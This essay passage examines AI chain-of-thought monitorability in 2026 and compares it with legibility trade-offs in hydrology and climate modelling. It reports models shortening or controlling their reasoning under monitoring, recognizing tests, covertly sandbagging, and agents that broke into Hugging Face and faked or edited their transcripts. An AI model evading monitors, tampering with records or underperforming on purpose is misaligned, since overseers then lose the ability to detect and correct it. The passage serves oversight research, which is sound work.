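No developer reported all five disclosures, and differences in tests make the companies hard to compare. But each disclosure was already made by at least one developer, so reporting all five would require little that is technically new. Davies scored the 21 candidate disclosures, and Oliver Guest, co-author of an earlier version of the paper, reviewed the scores. They consulted about ten researchers, but other experts might choose a different five.

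### Monitorability in late 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. It also found no significant loss of monitorability in two of its large reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn from rewards for successful answers, but warned that larger runs might turn out differently.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's document on the model, which reports much lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol's across most output lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore can't fully explain the drop.

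The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar trends across several developers' models. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported results from pre-release tests and found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

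The largest change was in reasoning without text. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

The result weakens but doesn't refute the argument that a model must write down its reasoning. If the 40-minute limit on mathematics problems is a fair guide to other work, a model may still need notes to complete a task that takes a person several days. For shorter tasks, a monitor has to rely more on a model's tendency to write down its reasoning when it doesn't need to.

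AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. The companies' own results vary. Davies and Bearman report that Astra had substantially more control over its chain of thought than two earlier OpenAI models. The increase was slight for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for text length.

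Another problem is that models may behave differently when they detect a test. When AISI ran one test on Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them about a monitor. Test results may therefore be a poor guide to how openly a model reasons in normal use.

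AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a long time to plan. For example, when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent. But AISI's researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### What developers have agreed to

OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may need to accept a monitorability tax as they use more capable models for higher-stakes work, but its stated commitments are narrower. It aims to avoid strong direct training pressure on chains of thought, and it has promised to publish monitorability results for its leading reasoning models for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI can keep both commitments and still release a model that is harder to monitor.

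OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. When Astra was released, Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' reasoning would keep getting harder.

Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. The company may give outside evaluators access to the raw reasoning if a safety check justifies it. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. It says it would generally try to share relevant details of a model's architecture with evaluators, but that these details could easily leak. In these statements, both companies offer outsiders more information, but neither sets a level of monitorability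 below which it would hold back a model.

Davies and Bearman hope that publishing comparable results would make a decline in monitorability embarrassing, but they concede that Astra's release suggests embarrassment may not be enough. Most leading developers appear to regard monitorability as important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will do the same.

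## How far the comparison with AI holds

Hydrologists and climate modelers have been choosing between legibility and accuracy for much longer than AI developers have. Using their experience to decide how much to give up for monitorable AI is an argument by analogy, and it is only as strong as the similarities between their fields and AI. Researchers in these fields did not draw most of the comparisons with AI themselves, so unless a source is named, each comparison is an inference from separate bodies of evidence.

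### Similarities

A language model can bypass its written reasoning, much as the networks in river hybrids bypassed readable stores, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that this ability has limits. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes the company's finding that Astra did not seem able to conceal its reasoning on tasks that require written steps. OpenAI inferred that evasion may occur mostly in misbehavior that doesn't require them.

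Mowshowitz objects that notes can help with a forbidden plan without revealing it. For example, a revolutionary can still write down train times in a notebook that the secret police will read. Unlike the unused baseflow store, these notes contribute to the result, but they don't help a monitor detect the plan.

In both fields, good results under familiar conditions are also a weak guide to results under unfamiliar ones. The Swiss LSTM scored 0.84 on ordinary weather, but its predictions had a ceiling far below the largest flood in its own data. In AI, the unfamiliar case can be the next model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may be unable to disguise it either. By September that reassurance was out of date, because Astra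 managed the requested control 60.9% of the time on chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens. On chains of that length, GPT-5.5 Thinking had succeeded only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI's earlier research had also found that reinforcement learning reduced this control, but in Astra it increased as that training went on.

Equifinality also has a close counterpart in AI. A model may score badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The score is the same either way, just as two pairs of parameters gave the same river flow. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Mowshowitz suggests comparing results across many kinds of test, because a sandbagging model has to keep its scores consistent. Hydrologists use extra rain gauges similarly. In both cases, the new measurements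 help only if the rival explanations predict different results.

Finally, people in both fields more readily accept a loss of accuracy or capability for the sake of legibility when the loss is small. Most climate modelers gave up flux adjustment only when better components had made the loss of accuracy tolerable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an AI industry body, gives an example of a change developers might reject, one that would raise capability slightly but make the reasoning much harder to read. It warns that other considerations may override even this advice.

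How much developers would give up by avoiding opaque designs is uncertain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes an estimate from one experiment on looped transformers, in which running the looped layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many weights. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion weights would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. That reduction is real, but small enough that a developer could plausibly forgo it.

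### A river does not react to its gauge

Withholding a flood from a model's training data doesn't change the size of the flood, but researchers testing an AI can't assume that the test leaves its behavior unchanged. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, the model shortened its reasoning more on tasks that involved misbehavior than on others. Monitors that also saw its actions still worked reliably. Mowshowitz points out that Astra's overall drop in monitorability came mainly from tests where a model would have a reason to hide something, and that some other tests showed hardly any drop. An average over all the tests therefore understates the drop where a model has a reason to hide something, which is where monitoring matters most.

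The agents that broke into Hugging Face went further and researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, according to a finding by the evaluator METR quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. A faulty rain gauge can also mislead a hydrologist, but the fault isn't caused by the river being studied.

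A model's chain of thought can become harder to monitor even without deliberate concealment. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies what happens when the training reward doesn't match what the developer wants, and lists other pressures, such as graders accidentally seeing the reasoning. In the river hybrids, training for accuracy was enough to make a network bypass a store. Unlike an AI model, which may act differently when monitored, the hybrid behaved according to its inputs and structure, whether or not a hydrologist was looking.

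Passing tests is weaker evidence of good behavior when a model can recognize them. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it suspects one. If it never recognized tests, it would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten in a row. If it recognized 98% of them, it would misbehave in only 1% of tests and have a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. A well-behaved model would pass all 100, so that result favors good behavior by less than 3 to 1. If the model recognized every test, no number of passes would distinguish it from a well-behaved one.

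### Physical law and the depth limit

Water is conserved in every catchment, and scientists confirmed this independently of any river model. A hydrologist who builds conservation into a river model such as HBV may still misjudge how much water each store holds, but the model will not lose any water. No independently confirmed law provides a similar guarantee for a chain of thought.

The nearest equivalent is a limit on how many calculations a model can do one after another before it has to write something. Researchers call this limit the *opaque serial depth*. Anyone who knows the model's design can calculate it, much as anyone with an LSTM's weights can calculate its ceiling. After the reports about Astra's looped design, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which relieved several critics who had expected far worse.

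A limit of this kind rules out little unless it is very low. The researcher Geoffrey Irving reports hearing this from experts in circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of a given depth can compute. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also cites a rough finding that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of task a model can do without written reasoning. By that rule, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long ($2^{\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$). Looping the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and the experiments had several confounding factors.

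An outside test does show that Astra can do an unusual amount of reasoning without writing it down. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested whether models could work out the final value of a variable after a series of additions, with no written reasoning. Astra could handle series about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could before its success rate fell to half.

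An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, defends relying on the text without any such guarantee. It argues that every view of an AI system is partial, including its actions and internal activations, so a view should be judged by whether it lets an observer identify the behavior in question. That standard is reasonable, and it means that trust in a chain of thought rests on test results. Such trust is much more like trust in Google's river model than like the belief that water is conserved.

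### Forecasting and catching misconduct

Hydrologists and climate modelers want legible models because they hope to predict better and understand more. If a readable part helps with neither, they can drop it. People who oversee AI also want evidence of what a system was trying to do, partly so that someone can be held responsible. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinize. When METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts.

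The difference in purpose affects where legibility is worth the trade-off. A monitor that sees only actions can catch most destructive ones. It has much more trouble detecting sandbagging, or a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, since the actions look innocent. Written reasoning therefore helps most when actions reveal little. River forecasting has no equivalent problem, because forecasts can eventually be checked against the observed flow.

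The purposes do overlap. Developers have used chains of thought to find faulty tests, as climate modelers used CESM2's separate cloud schemes to find a faulty limit on ice crystals. The geoscience record applies fairly well to that kind of repair work.

### Competition

A national river service can keep an older model without losing its users to a rival, but an AI company may not be able to. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, notes that looping can cut the computing needed for each request at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*,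 reports that some people thought no company should take even a small step in this direction, so that nobody gets used to trading monitorability for performance.

Some evidence suggests that competition won't push depth up without limit. Published looped models have used fewer loops as they have grown. One with 3.5 billion weights averaged 32 loops, while the largest, with 20 billion, uses two. Looping twice may be the best use of computing power, although nobody outside the leading companies knows whether that holds for models the size of Astra.

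Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. Mowshowitz thinks irresponsible developers will reach the same bottleneck, since few customers want a powerful system they can't rely on. Regulation may help a little. Constantin says that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report on monitorability in a filing with the EU's AI Office. This lets a regulator see a decline, but developers could still profit from it.

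### The case for paying now

The strongest argument for making a sacrifice today to keep AI monitorable is that chain-of-thought monitoring already works and has no good replacement. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked developers to take monitorability into account. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and says losing it would be a major tragedy. Nanda isn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but is worried about what might follow.

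The loss might also be hard to reverse. Climate modelers could switch flux adjustment on or off between runs, but the researcher Alex Mallen expects that if groups of agents learn to communicate in internal states instead of words, switching them back to natural language would be very expensive.

Few people on this side would preserve monitorability whatever the sacrifice. Mowshowitz rejects both refusing every technique that reduces monitorability and adopting every technique that improves it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak says most policies for preserving monitorability have complicated trade-offs. His only unreserved recommendation is that developers measure monitorability and use the measurements in their decisions. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a co-author of a paper on such policies, is more hesitant, leaning toward preserving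 readable reasoning but describing a real risk that the policies would backfire. It also calls for research into how large the efficiency gains from opaque reasoning would be, since those gains determine whether an agreement among companies is feasible.

OpenAI has said it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed it.

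### The case for paying nothing

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that a chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard. Achiam thinks protecting it has been worthwhile so far but opposes making legibility a principle, on the grounds that any strategy built on that principle will eventually fail. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, agrees and would preserve the ability to monitor models by other means. This employee predicts that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal states will be better in every respect than those that read its text.

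Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Achiam answered that the technique is too brittle to be a sound basis for safety, so coordinating everyone around it is bad strategy. Shavit then pointed to research that measures how far monitors can rely on the text. Greenblatt doubted roon's forecast and noted that it could come true in an unwelcome way, if the text loses nearly all its value while the alternatives hardly improve.

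Shavit has the stronger argument about the present. A flood forecasting service doesn't switch off its old model because a better one may arrive. Achiam's warning about dependence is still sound, but it is compatible with making temporary sacrifices for monitorability.

Some evidence supports reading opaque models directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that monitorability depends more on the type of task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written out. But reading internals has not yet been shown to work on the hardest cases. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks by agents in complex environments. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators could not query the main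 model involved, and their 91-page report does not mention interpretability.

The remaining option is to rely on behavior. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that people can rarely predict what a complex system will do from detailed knowledge of its internals, and that the most efficient way to find out is to run it in the environment in question, with safeguards like those of a high-security virus laboratory. A commenter, Erik, replied that coarse predictions may still be possible. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's individual moves without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win.

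A model that behaves differently when observed defeats behavioral tests, but Henry argues that it doesn't obviously defeat attempts to read what the network is computing. Anyone unwilling to give up performance for legible reasoning therefore needs either interpretability that works at least coarsely or tests that models can't recognize. Developers don't yet have a dependable form of either.

### The case for waiting

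The record in hydrology is encouraging for people who expect research to remove the trade-off between legibility and accuracy. Seven years after LSTMs overtook conceptual models, CaRT+ came within about 0.01 of the LSTM's score on rivers with flow records. In AI, the best evidence comes from Bakker and Anwar, whose extra training stage repaired three models with degraded reasoning. It also made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict from the text of models that nobody had degraded. Neither researcher claims that the trade-off will vanish.

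One weakness of the precedent is that Xia had a fixed target. River records contain limited information, and the LSTM's 2019 score was already close to the best anyone has achieved from one weather dataset. AI developers keep moving the target, because models that predict text better also tend to need less written reasoning, as Pachocki and colleagues and draganover found.

Kahn quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI can do things to strengthen this kind of monitoring, but researchers have already tried simply asking Astra to make its reasoning more monitorable, and that didn't work. Research may make a model of fixed ability easier to monitor while the newest model becomes harder to monitor.

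### A rule for the price

Since most participants accept that some price would be too high, it helps to write the comparison down. Let $c$ be the cost of keeping a system monitorable. A developer should accept it if

$$c < p \times L \times d \times f$$

where $p$ is the chance of a serious failure, $L$ is the loss it would cause, $d$ is the share of failures the monitor detects when it can read the decisive reasoning, and $f$ is the share of decisive reasoning that passes through the legible part. This is ordinary expected-loss arithmetic and not any developer's policy.

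Suppose the chance of failure is 1% and the loss is 1,000, in the same units as the cost. The expected loss is then 10, and a monitor with a detection rate of 0.8 could avert at most 8 of that. The limit on the cost is 4 if half of the decisive reasoning appears in the text, and 7.2 if 90% does. A developer should therefore be willing to spend up to 3.2 to raise $f$ from 0.5 to 0.9.

People who disagree about whether to sacrifice anything for monitorability largely disagree about these quantities. Nanda and Shavit think $d \times f$ is high enough now to be worth protecting. Achiam expects $f$ to collapse, and roon expects another kind of monitor to do the same job without the sacrifice. Bakker and Anwar are trying to raise $f$ while sacrificing little.

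Nobody can measure $f$ directly. The coverage score in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* comes close, though a model may not have used the steps it wrote. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. If a new design raises ability without written reasoning unusually fast, more of the reasoning has probably become invisible. Redwood also recommends examining real misbehavior for the largest step that the model didn't write down, which is closer to what the rule requires.

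The rule leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions change the answer more than the choice between 0.5 and 0.9 does. Starting from the limit of 7.2:

| Added assumption | New limit |
|---|---|
| False alarms cost 2 | 5.2 |
| People manage to stop only half of the failures the monitor detects | 3.6 |
| A monitor that sees only actions already catches 60% of failures | 2.9 |
| Only 20% of the decisive reasoning appears in the text when a model is misbehaving | 1.6 |
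| The developer bears only a tenth of the loss | 0.7 |

(Each line changes one thing. The line about actions assumes that reading the reasoning catches the remaining failures at the same rate as the others.)

The figure falls to 1.6 because models respond to observation. A hydrologist can estimate an average for a river model and apply it to the next flood of the same kind. For an AI system, the average may be 90% over harmless tasks but far lower over the few harmful ones, and the rule should use only the lower figure.

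The fall to 0.7 explains much of the competitive pressure. A sacrifice of 3 is worthwhile for society, which would bear the whole loss, but not for the company deciding. A company may also doubt that the sacrifice will prevent the loss, since a competitor's less monitorable model could cause the same harm. This is the best argument for a shared standard. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for mandatory safety requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Redwood Research makes a more modest proposal, in which companies would publish how they intend to trade performance against monitorability and let outsiders check whether they comply.

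Other omissions favor accepting weaker performance in exchange for readable reasoning. Readable reasoning helps developers repair faulty training, which is useful even if no serious failure occurs. A weaker model may also be less able to cause a serious failure, so choosing one could lower $p$ as well. Finally, the rule treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10, which is a poor guide when recovery from the larger loss would be impossible.

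The least certain number is $p$. Hydrologists estimate the chance of a 50-year flood from decades of measurements on many rivers. Nobody has a comparable record of serious AI failures, so a reasonable estimate of $p$ could be 0.1% or 10%. With $f$ at 0.9, the limit on the cost would range from 0.72 to 72.
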